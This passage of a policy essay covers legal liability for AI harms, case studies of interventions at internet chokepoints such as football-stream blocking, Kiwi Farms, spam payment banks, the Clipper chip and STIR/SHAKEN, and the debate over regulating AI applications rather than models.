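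Section 230 is absent from most of these arguments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that companies have little reason to risk an unfavourable ruling on it when they can win on other grounds. Recent social media cases would not reassure them. Boies Schiller Flexner reports that in June 2026 a California judge upheld a multimillion-dollar verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child, after both companies argued that Section 230 barred the claims. On 1 December the families suing OpenAI were still waiting to learn whether it could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

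### Legislating the answer

Some members of Congress want to settle the question by statute. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed to deny generative AI any Section 230 protection. Brown objects that this would ignore cases where the user is mainly to blame, and that smaller companies might withdraw useful tools. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would instead protect developers from civil suits over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, provided the developers publish technical documentation and keep it current. The bill is based on the idea that professionals are best placed to catch mistakes, but a doctor may be unable to notice a flaw built into the model.

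The EU has gone further towards liability. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. That avoids the American dispute over whether software is a product or a service. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove that the company was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be sound.

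Under the Directive, if a defective component makes a product defective, the makers of the component and the product are both liable, and the victim can recover the full amount from either. A hospital patient injured by a faulty triage tool could probably sue both the software firm and the developer of the model inside it, if the model caused the defect.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has significant gaps, however. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may cover some open-weight models. Its recitals also state that information is not a product, so a court will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is a software defect or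 just bad information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice refused to impose product liability for bad information of this kind, an error in a newspaper's health column.

### What damages can do about very large harms

Liability after harm has an advantage over rules made in advance because nobody has to predict which layer will cause the harm. Developers and deployers know more about their systems than a legislature does, and the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Lawsuits also bring out evidence. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to hand over an alleged stalker's chat logs and kept his account blocked. A court could not so easily block a private copy of an open-weight model.

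This works much less well for rare and enormous harms because a company can't pay more than it has, which the economist Steven Shavell called the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. If an accident has probability *p* and would cause harm *H*, its expected cost to society is *pH*, but the expected cost to a company with assets *A* is at most *p* times the smaller of *H* and *A*. Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary model from the first section, has assets of $50 billion, and its next model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer's expected bill is at most $50 million. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth the money for society, but not for the developer's shareholders.

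Liability can also be hard to prove. A victim of a biological attack would have to show that a particular model gave the attacker help that mattered, and after *Taamneh* a claim for aiding the attack would also require culpable participation. If an AI agent acts on its own, the parties may dispute whose act it was. The Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that under federal hacking law a person, not an agent, does the "accessing", but Masnick notes on Techdirt's *negligence* page that it can be hard to work out which person. Courts are also slow. The final ruling in *Cox* came in 2026 for infringement in 2013 and 2014, a delay that would span many generations of AI models.

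In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution. Courts would award extra damages in smaller cases whose causes resemble those of a possible catastrophe, so that developers would pay for the larger risk while they still could. Developers would also have to carry insurance. This would improve incentives if small accidents usually come before large ones. But juries would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and the proposal would not help if a disaster occurred before any smaller case had been tried.

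## When has intervening in internet infrastructure worked, and when has it failed?

Lawsuits come only after the harm, so governments and companies have also tried to stop abuse earlier by acting on something abusers need, such as an internet address, hosting company, bank account or protocol. In the six cases below, four things seem to have mattered most: how few operators controlled it, whether they could tell bad traffic from good, how hard it was for the target to switch to an alternative, and whether the operators had their own reasons to act.

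### Blocking addresses and names

Italy and Spain have both tried blocking illegal streams of live football. Every machine on the public internet has a numerical address, and a directory called the domain name system translates names such as example.com into those addresses. To block a stream, an internet provider can drop all traffic to an address or stop its own copy of the directory from translating a name.

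Italy's blocking system, Piracy Shield, started in February 2024. Copyright holders enter IP addresses and domain names on a platform owned by AGCOM, the communications regulator, and Italian internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Neither AGCOM nor the providers check the claims first. AGCOM doesn't publish the list of blocked sites, so the owner of a wrongly blocked site may never learn why Italian visitors have disappeared.

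Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues (2025), in *90th Minute*, had to reconstruct the list before they could study it. They started with a leaked copy on the code-sharing site GitHub. The person who posted it described it as random data, but the researchers checked the entries against AGCOM's lookup page and another run by an Italian internet provider, and found that they were real. By June 2025 the platform had blocked 10,918 addresses and 42,654 names.

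The researchers then searched domain records for other sites that depended on the blocked addresses and names. They found 7,114, of which 1,931 still responded. When they checked those by hand, 617 were related to streaming, 510 were not, and the rest couldn't be classified. The 510 included the sites of a car mechanic and a nunnery, and 19 Albanian sites that shared one address. All but two of the 510 were affected by blocked addresses rather than blocked names. Another 665 unrelated sites had been blocked earlier. Affected domains stayed blocked for about 320 days on average. These are minimum figures, because the researchers could see only part of the domain name system and could not classify sites that had since gone offline.

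The mistakes have two main causes. The first is that one address can serve many sites. Less than a month after the launch, blocking a single address made more than 40,000 sites unreachable from Italy, because the address belonged to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other people's websites and protects them from attack. The second is that addresses change hands. At least 24% of the blocked addresses were leased, and when a streamer gives one up, the next customer to lease it is blocked too. Almost 99% of the addresses were still on the blocklist in June 2025.

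Blocking a domain name is more precise, but it can also disrupt legitimate services. In October 2024 a copyright holder reported a domain name that Google Drive and YouTube rely on, and both services went down in Italy for several hours.

Spain's blocks are shorter. In December 2024 a Barcelona court told internet providers to block addresses that pirates were using to stream matches from LaLiga, the top Spanish football league, and most providers lift the blocks soon after each match. *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* (2026), by OONI, a nonprofit that monitors internet censorship, tested the effect from volunteers' internet connections. It found that between January and June 2026 the blocks affected about 554,500 of the 9.2 million domains it checked, or roughly 6%. During most matches, blocking between 4 and 20 addresses in an hour affected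 more than 400,000 domains. About 90% of the affected domains were on Cloudflare's network, and a single address at Squarespace, which hosts websites for small businesses, served 18,592. The affected domains included those of the Australian Senate and Amnesty International's Irish branch.

The Spanish figure is about a thousand times the Italian one, but the two studies counted different things. Sommese and colleagues counted live sites that they had confirmed were unrelated to streaming, while OONI counted every domain on its list that pointed to a blocked address. OONI did not record where domains pointed until May 2026, so it had to estimate the effect of earlier blocks from later records. Still, very few of half a million domains can have been pirate football streams.

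Neither study measured how many people watched pirated football, so the benefit is harder to judge than the damage. Some streamers appear to have moved. Of the 6,630 blocked names for which Sommese and colleagues had historical records, 4,039 later pointed to at least one address not on the blocklist, although some of these changes may have been routine. They also cite an earlier study that found no change in the share of Dutch people who used The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, after a Dutch court order against it.

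The European Union's ban on Russian state media had more effect. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU ordered internet providers to stop carrying outlets such as RT. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (Kristoff, Resing and colleagues, 2024) found that most complying providers blocked the outlets' domain names, but that coverage varied widely, even within one country, and people could often get around the blocks with little effort. It concluded that the sanctions had a "concrete but distinctly limited impact".

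The best argument for blocking IP addresses is that sometimes nothing else is available, as when a hosting company refuses to cooperate. According to OONI, a 2023 paper from the EU's intellectual property office made this argument and added that a small number of servers can supply many pirate services. The paper also advised governments not to block shared addresses and to block only during the match. Spain limited its blocks to match times but still blocked shared addresses. The argument is weaker in Italy, because 77% of the addresses on the blocklist were inside the EU, where copyright holders can take the people behind a stream, or their hosts, to court.

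These results roughly match what Solum and Chung's fit thesis predicts, since an address alone gives very little information about the content there.

### Refusing to serve Kiwi Farms

A website's service providers can identify their customer more easily than a stranger can identify what is behind an internet address. Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members organise harassment, often of transgender, disabled or autistic people. In August 2022 one of them falsely told police in Ontario that a Canadian transgender activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She then started a Twitter campaign to persuade technology companies to drop the forum.

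The campaign's main target was Cloudflare, which protected Kiwi Farms from denial-of-service attacks (floods of junk traffic that knock a site offline). Cloudflare first said it should act only on a court order. On 3 September, 12 days after the campaign began, it dropped the forum, saying that the threat to life was immediate and the legal process too slow. Other companies followed, including, in October, several of the roughly 15 "tier 1" networks that form the internet's backbone. Kiwi Farms went completely offline for about a week in September and about another week in October.

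*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) compares the forum's activity before and after the intervention, using public posts that the researchers had been collecting for years. By the end of December 2022, posts, active users and visits had all fallen by about half. Core members, the 9% of users who had written 80% of the posts, were the most likely to stay, and about half did. About 87% of casual users left. Activity on the forum's main rival barely changed, which suggests that users did not just move there and that a general decline in such forums explains little of the fall. Some discussion moved to the messaging app Telegram, but most of it returned when the forum did.

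The publicity also had drawbacks. Worldwide searches for Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's announcement. About 1,500 new users joined, and for the first two weeks an automated tool rated their posts 2 to 2.5 times as toxic as usual.

The pressure on Kiwi Farms' suppliers didn't last. The campaign peaked at almost 900 tweets a day, fell below 100 a day within a few weeks, and then almost stopped. Yen (2025), in *Cutting a Hydra's Head*, followed what happened next through the operator's public messages. According to the operator, no backbone network was still blocking the site by January 2023. By then he had begun to build his own defences. Kiwi Farms stayed up during a major Cloudflare failure in November 2025 that took down many of Cloudflare's customers, and it was still online that December.

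Even the halving of activity may not have lasted. Vu and colleagues write that the forum recovered from further attacks in 2023 and at one point reached "the same activity level as before the interruption", though it is unclear which interruption they mean.

The campaign failed to close Kiwi Farms but reduced its audience for at least several months, so whether it succeeded depends on the aim. Nobody knows whether it reduced harassment, because there are no good data on offline harassment. Vu and colleagues doubt that cutting off a site's suppliers one at a time can work while the people who maintain it remain free and determined. Yen is somewhat more hopeful, because most sites don't have such a skilled and persistent operator.

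### Closing spammers' bank accounts

Someone who sells fake Viagra or counterfeit software by spam needs a way to collect payment. In 2011 a group of computer scientists traced this trade from the email to the delivery. They bought goods from the advertised sites with Visa cards and worked with the card issuer to identify the banks that received the payments. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, served the sellers behind more than 95% of the spam.

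Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One registrar, a company that sells domain names, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a spammer who lost a domain could replace it within minutes for a few dollars. Replacing an account for card payments took days or weeks, because few banks would accept such risky customers. These banks also commonly held back about 10% of a seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines, and a seller whose account closed could lose that money.

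Card companies and trademark owners soon used this weakness. A trademark owner would buy something from a suspicious site and report it to Visa or MasterCard. The card network would identify the seller's bank and tell it to deal with the seller or face fines, which rose with each further violation. A bank that refused could eventually lose the right to handle card payments.

In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues tracked this at 40 sales organisations, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. Over about two years they made 429 successful test purchases and recorded which account received each payment. They also learned when trademark owners had complained about particular accounts, so they could compare what happened after an account disappeared with and without a complaint.

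| What happened next | 185 accounts without a complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The seller used another account at the same bank | 36% | about 10% |
| The seller moved to a different bank | about 45% | 69% |
| No later test purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints therefore seem to have forced sellers to leave their banks, but the difference between 18% and 21% is too small to show that complaints put them out of business. The results also varied by trade. Among accounts with complaints, no later purchase succeeded for 6 of the 16 software accounts, compared with 4 of the 32 pharmacy accounts.

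Six accounts are not many, but other evidence also suggests that the software campaign worked. One large manufacturer had targeted all of the sellers and then each new account they opened, so a bank that took them on could expect trouble almost immediately. Several sellers told their business partners that they were closing. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later, the same member reported that all the programmes had closed.

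The online pharmacies were richer and faced less systematic pressure, and many survived, but the pressure still cost them money. Some started to demand identity documents to keep out investigators, which also drove away real customers. Others disguised what they were selling, which put them at greater risk of losing their accounts.

Customers can also find it hard to switch payment methods. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) studied the leaked customer database of a business that sold denial-of-service attacks. After the business lost access to PayPal and began to rely on Bitcoin, customers who had paid by ordinary means were unlikely to switch. Cryptocurrency is easier to buy now than it was a decade ago, so cutting off PayPal might achieve less today.

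Cutting off payment services also works only against people who depend on sales. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that much spam doesn't sell anything directly. Kiwi Farms lost access to Visa, Mastercard and PayPal in 2016, but its activity did not fall.

Banks and payment companies that can close a counterfeiter's account can also close anyone else's. PayPal stopped handling payments for lawful adult material in 2003. Since then, they have cut off sex workers, and even sellers of sex toys and corsets, often without warning or any right of appeal.

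### The Clipper chip

In the Clipper affair, the US government tried to create a chokepoint where none existed. In 1992, AT&T announced a device that could encrypt ordinary telephone calls. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) quickly designed an alternative. It was meant to give the public strong encryption that police could still decrypt when they had legal authority.

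*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains how this "key escrow" worked. For each call, two devices agreed on a secret number, the session key, that scrambled and unscrambled the conversation. A device with a Clipper chip also had to send a copy of the session key, locked with the chip's own second key. Two government agencies each held half of that second key. Investigators with a wiretap could ask both agencies for their halves, unlock the session key and listen to the call.

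The plan depended on people choosing to use Clipper, because American law let them encrypt their calls however they liked. But the government had some influence over manufacturers. It treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes, so companies needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad, and it would exempt products with Clipper. It also persuaded AT&T to put the chip in its telephone device, partly by promising to buy a large number. According to a government memo in the archive of EPIC (1993), a privacy group, the order was for 9,000 devices for about $9 million.

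The Clipper chip was a commercial failure. AT&T was the only company that sold a full product with it. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the only major customer, and most of the devices it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. Criminals had an obvious reason to avoid encryption that the government had said it could read. Everyone else could get software without the back door, and Crypto Museum reports that programmers released several strong encryption packages in response to the plan, some for telephone calls.

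One of the chip's safeguards was also weak. In 1994 Blaze, who worked at AT&T's own research laboratory, found that a user could get around it and keep the encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. This was embarrassing, but Clipper would probably have failed anyway, because hardly anyone wanted it.

The export rules had more effect than the chip. Blaze recalls that the rules discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products and standards, and that the dispute preoccupied cryptographers while engineers were developing the web's basic technology.

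### Adding security late

Those foundations were already insecure for other reasons. The internet began as a small network of researchers who mostly trusted each other. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those then online. Around the same time the researcher Steve Bellovin described serious flaws in the internet's basic protocols, including that they didn't check whether a packet really came from its stated source address.

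*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how long repairs to internet infrastructure have taken. The web is the most successful example. Its original protocol, HTTP, sends pages unencrypted, so anyone along the route can read or change them. Engineers had developed the encrypted version, HTTPS, by the late 1990s and published it as a standard in 2000. For years sites used it mainly for payments, where the card industry required it. In 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default, and most smaller sites did not support encryption at all.

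Websites were slow to adopt HTTPS even though the technology existed. A site needs a certificate to prove its identity before it can use HTTPS, and certificates cost money and were hard to install. Sites that went without one lost almost nothing. Three changes made encryption widespread. Let's Encrypt offered free certificates and made them much easier to install, browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

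Repairs deeper in the network have gone more slowly.

- IPv6, a newer system of addresses, became a standard in 1998 and reaches only about half of internet users. It doesn't work directly with the old system, so early adopters had to pay for both.
- DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the domain name system, so that a criminal can't secretly redirect people to a false address. It dates from 2005, and its adoption rate is still in single digits.
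- RPKI lets networks check whether another network has the right to announce that it can deliver traffic to a given set of addresses. It has only recently reached 50% coverage.

IPv6 is mainly a response to a shortage of addresses, so it is a weaker example of security added late than the other two, but it spread slowly for similar reasons. A network that adopts RPKI gets much of the benefit only when other networks use it too, whereas HTTPS protects a shop's customers as soon as the shop adopts it. There is also no equivalent of the browser, a program that nearly everyone uses and a few companies control, which could put pressure on those who delay.

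Late repairs cost more for other reasons too. Engineers have to avoid interrupting services that people already rely on, and they usually have to keep supporting older, less secure versions, which attackers can exploit. People used to a free, insecure product may also refuse to pay for a secure one, even if they would have paid when they had no alternative.

Bucknall and colleagues think this may be happening again with the protocols that connect AI agents to other software. Anthropic released the most popular of these, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, and it had tens of thousands of servers by early 2026. In one study they cite, 96.6% of the tested servers that controlled who could connect had a flaw in how they registered new software. MCP's maintainers introduced a better method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so existing software would still work.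 In April 2026 a security company proposed another repair, which would have stopped every existing server of one common type from starting until its developer updated it. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was not a flaw in MCP and that application developers were responsible for the safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a security deficit are present in MCP and that each new server makes changes harder, though they do not claim to have measured such a deficit.

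### Signing telephone calls

American telephone companies are making a similar repair, but because the law requires it. Automated "robocalls" often display a false number, so a fraudster overseas can seem to be a neighbour or the tax office. In 2019 Congress told the FCC to require caller-ID authentication, and companies have been introducing it for roughly five years (Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*).

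Under the system, known as STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature with one of three grades. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use it to decide whether to label or block the call. Signatures also help investigators trace calls to their source.

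Most calls still arrive without a STIR/SHAKEN attestation. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), 41% of calls arrived with one (28.2% at level A, 3.9% at B and 8.9% at C). TransNexus sells call-authentication software, and its figures come from companies that use its products, so the national rate may differ.

The gap is mostly among small companies. TNS (2025), another supplier to the industry, found that 84% of traffic between the largest American carriers carried a signature in the first half of 2025. BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers* reports that only 17.5% of calls between smaller carriers did in 2025. Many small carriers still use older equipment that can't pass signatures on. TransNexus suspects that some companies route calls through such equipment to hide where the calls came from.

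A signature also doesn't show that anyone wants the call. Displaying a different number can be legitimate, as when a business shows its main number on outgoing calls (FCC, 2026). Conversely, a fraudster with a real number can get an A attestation. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (TransNexus, 2026) shows that some signed calls were still robocalls, and TNS reported in February 2026 that an A attestation had become a weaker reason to trust a call.

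It is hard to say how many robocalls STIR/SHAKEN has prevented, partly because regulators have focused on whether companies were using it. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025) reports that the FCC was still asking that year whether to judge the system by its effect on illegal calls. The agency had already extended the system's requirements to companies that carry calls partway along their route or bring them in from abroad. The FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) proposed stricter standards for signatures and closer checks on the companies from which carriers accept calls.

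### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares the cases on the four conditions. I split late security into two rows because it turned out so differently on the web and in the deeper parts of the network. For the repairs, the third condition is what a party loses by refusing to adopt them.

| Case | Few operators at the chokepoint? | Can they tell bad from good? | Is it costly to avoid? | Do they have their own reasons to act? | Result |
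|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football blocks in Italy and Spain | Partly: few internet providers, but many places to host a stream | No, if sites share an address | No | No, they act under orders | Heavy damage to unrelated sites, no proven fall in piracy |
| Kiwi Farms | Partly: a few large companies, but others can replace them | Yes | Yes at first, less so later | Only while the public pressure lasted | Activity halved for some months, but the forum survived |
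| Spammers' banks | Yes | Mostly, through test purchases | Yes | Yes, because of the fines | Counterfeit software sales collapsed, pharmacies survived |
| Clipper chip | No, anyone could write encryption software | Not by itself: police chose the targets | No | Little, apart from export rights and government orders | Almost nobody bought it |
| Web encryption | Yes, a few browser makers | Yes, a browser can see whether a connection is encrypted | Yes, once browsers showed warnings | Yes | Widespread, after almost two decades |
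| Routing and addressing repairs | No | Partly, once enough networks take part | No | Weak, since much of the benefit goes to others | Slow and incomplete |
| Signed telephone calls | No, there are many small carriers | Partly: a signature does not show intent | No | Weak among small carriers | Most calls still arrive unsigned |

Web encryption and the campaign against counterfeit software are the two clearest successes and the only cases that met all four conditions. But seven cases, which researchers chose to study for their own reasons, can't show that every condition is necessary. The Kiwi Farms case suggests that meeting only some of them can bring partial or temporary success.

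Having few operators makes an intervention stronger but not more accurate. Cloudflare's size made it an attractive company for campaigners against Kiwi Farms to pressure, and it also explains why blocking a handful of IP addresses in Spain could affect hundreds of thousands of domains. Having few operators also helps little if the target can easily move elsewhere, as the spammers did when they lost a domain.

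Solum and Chung explain why interventions misfire by the distance between layers of the network. The bank cases add to this account because a bank account isn't in any of those layers, yet it was still a fairly precise place to act. Each account belonged to one seller, and an investigator could find out what that seller was selling by making a small purchase. Whether an intervention misfires seems to depend on how much the operator knows, or can cheaply find out, about the party it is about to cut off. Distance between layers is a good guide to this inside the network but is much less useful outside it.

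Laws and contracts can also give operators a reason to act that they would otherwise lack, but the results depend heavily on what the rules reward. Visa could fine a bank again if it kept serving counterfeiters, so the bank had a reason to drop them. Italian internet providers must block an address within 30 minutes, and the law gives them no role in deciding whether the block is justified. American telephone companies must sign calls, but some sign many robocalls.

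## What is the case for regulating applications and leaving models alone?

The best-known argument against regulating AI models is that a model often has too little information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, so its developer cannot make it safe for every use. Blocking an internet address often goes wrong for a similar reason, because the address alone gives little information about the sites behind it. People who would regulate applications instead also cite regulators' expertise, the burden on toolmakers, free speech and the history of technology law. Many add that rules on use would be lighter, and bills in Texas and Colorado offer some evidence about that.

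### Safety depends on context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property* that safety depends on the context in which a model is used. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that lure people to a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful content is in the web page or attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. To reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails, including ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

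According to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), safety engineers have traditionally taken a similar approach, assessing a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mostly to misuse. They also make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, which they think developers should train models to refuse to produce. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the application level, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides are fairly close, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not think testing or training models for safety is useless.

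A bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that AI agents now have much more context. They imagined an AI system that gathers information from social media, writes the phishing email, steals the data and hides the traces. An agent that did all this would have plenty of evidence that it was committing a crime. A careful criminal could still split the work into innocent-looking pieces, and the argument holds for those pieces. But it covers less of what models do than it did when they mostly answered one request at a time.

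### Regulators who know the field

Medical, financial and aviation regulators already know what tends to go wrong in their fields, and they have legal powers over the organisations involved. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law. HIPAA predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but still governs how AI tools handle patients' data, because it regulates what happens to the data rather than the technology that processes it.

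HIPAA also shows the limits of this approach. It binds health providers, insurers and their contractors, so it generally does not protect someone who describes symptoms to an ordinary chatbot. It does little to make the chatbot's answers accurate. A health regulator that traces an error to the underlying model may have no power over the model's developer.

While the EU was drafting its AI Act, its member governments wanted developers of general-purpose models to meet standards for risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, thought this would not work, because a single language model might search legal documents, write advertisements, grade essays or detect abusive posts. Good design could not guarantee that the model would be safe and fair in all of these uses, or settle whether anyone should build a particular application.

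Engler proposes rules that would apply when somebody uses a model for a high-risk purpose, such as hiring, medicine, education or finance. A developer that wanted to sell its model for those purposes would have to hand over the model itself, with documentation of its data and training. The buyer could then test it as part of the finished product and would take full responsibility for the result. Such testing is harder when the model stays on the developer's servers, partly because the buyer pays for every query.

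Under Engler's proposal, companies that deploy applications would receive a copy of the underlying model. Sector regulators would then have one company to deal with, and that company could at least investigate a fault. But the weights of a leading model are among its developer's most valuable assets, and each extra copy makes theft more likely. Many hospitals and software firms would also lack the staff and computing power to examine the model. Engler acknowledges that the proposal would not reduce harassment, disinformation and other harms that come from models being widely available, and would probably make them slightly worse.

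### Toolmakers and small companies

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard compares model developers to the makers of web browsers, calculators and word processors, who cannot ensure that nobody uses their products to do harm. In a passage quoted on a blog (Willison, 2024), he argues that if the law made the creators of such tools liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create them. He would instead regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

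This is a good argument against making developers pay for every misuse of their models, but lawmakers have usually proposed something narrower. The duty of care in California's SB 1047 covered only disasters such as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. Any company that met the bill's cost threshold could afford lawyers. Texas's HB 1709 limited a developer's duty of care to known or foreseeable risks of discrimination from a system's "intended and contracted uses".

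Howard's concern applies better to small companies that modify someone else's model, because a loosely drafted law could treat them as developers. But most small companies only use AI, and rules on applications could burden them too unless the law exempts them.

### The historical argument

Perault's point about internet protocols is part of a broader claim that governments have long regulated how people use technology, not how companies make it. No single law governs how computers are built, and murder is a crime whether or not the killer used a hammer. Perault thinks existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair business practices cover most harms that people might cause with AI. Prosecutors may need technical training and more resources to enforce those laws, but new paperwork for developers would not help them convict people of fraud.

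Perault's employer, a16z, has a financial interest in this conclusion because it invests in AI start-ups, which could bear some of the costs of rules on development. That interest is a reason to look closely at the choice of examples, though not to reject the argument.

Governments do regulate how companies make some products, including medicines and aircraft. As Ball and Ramakrishnan note, American drug rules apply to individual drugs, not to the companies that make them. Almost everyone understands what a hammer can do, but someone who takes a pill usually cannot tell whether it is dangerous. A model is like a hammer when a fraudster uses the model to write a letter, because the fraudster knows what the letter is for and the law already forbids fraud. A model is more like a drug when a hidden flaw harms people who could not have detected it. The historical record therefore supports Perault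 for only some harms.

### Published weights and free speech

Since nobody can recall published weights, restrictions on an open-weight model mostly affect people who obey the law. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, adds that American law may protect published weights as speech.

This legal argument goes back to export controls on encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, but the State Department refused permission. Bernstein sued, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that the program's source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the court later withdrew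 this opinion to rehear the case, and that the government settled before the court could rule again. The opinion therefore has no legal force, but other courts have adopted similar reasoning.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, makes the most developed case for protecting models. Paradis argues that a language model's weights are data representing a body of human writing, not instructions, and that developers choose that writing much as an editor chooses what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority wrote that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive activity, even when algorithms do the curating. Paradis points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis concludes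 that laws on the size, development or publication of language models should face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Paradis thinks that rules on hazardous uses would be easier to defend.

Rozenshtein disagrees because people read source code, but even experts cannot read a list of billions of weights, which serves mainly to make a computer do something. Rozenshtein argues that weights do not become speech just because someone could learn from studying them, and cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's observation that handing over a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech.

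Paradis replies that the law protects the music on a CD even though nobody can read the etchings either. But a CD reproduces a particular recording, whereas a model can produce any number of contradictory texts that its developer never chose. So Rozenshtein's view seems more persuasive for a general rule on publishing weights, such as a duty to test a model first. Paradis's argument would be much stronger against a law that favoured models with particular political views. Still, Rozenshtein accepts that keeping people from using models might violate their rights, and Paradis accepts that some national security rules could survive strict scrutiny.

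Even if Paradis is right, the objection applies only in the United States, and it does not always favour regulating use. A rule on what a chatbot may tell people about medicine restricts speech more directly than a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities. HB 1709 raised a similar problem because it would have banned AI systems merely capable of producing unlawful sexual deepfakes. Fortune (2025) reported that Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who largely supported the bill, thought this provision raised free-speech concerns.

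### Texas: the job advertisement

Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute the common assumption that rules on use are lighter than rules on models. SB 1047 targeted the most advanced AI systems, which they estimate only five to ten American companies produce. The use-based HB 1709 would have covered all larger businesses that used AI as a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and much else.

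The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 1709) would have required a lot of work from deployers. They would have had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial change to the system. Each assessment would have described the system's purpose, data, known limitations and monitoring, as well as any risk of discrimination. Deployers would also have had to write a risk management plan and tell consumers which factors the system used. The attorney general could have fined a company $50,000 to $100,000 for each violation it failed to fix within 30 days of a warning. The bill reduced the burden somewhat, for example by letting one assessment cover several comparable systems.

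Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, which affects people's access to employment, so the business might have to write an impact assessment. They think an employer that uses a language model to help draft the job description could have to write one too.

The bill's text only partly supports this. Their small business would have been exempt. For larger employers, a factor was "substantial" only if it was likely to change the outcome and carried more weight than any other. A language model that tidied up a job description would rarely meet that test. The platform's algorithm is a harder case because, although it has little weight in who is hired, it may be the main factor in who learns of the job, and the bill defined a "consequential decision" broadly enough that it might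 include this.

Even then, the platform might have had to write the assessment, because it is unclear which of the two "deploys" the algorithm. The bill also required platforms to make advertisers agree not to use high-risk systems there in ways that could expose users to discrimination, but this did not settle the question. A large employer's lawyers might well have recommended an assessment to be safe. The example therefore exaggerates what the bill clearly required, but it shows how uncertain the bill was.

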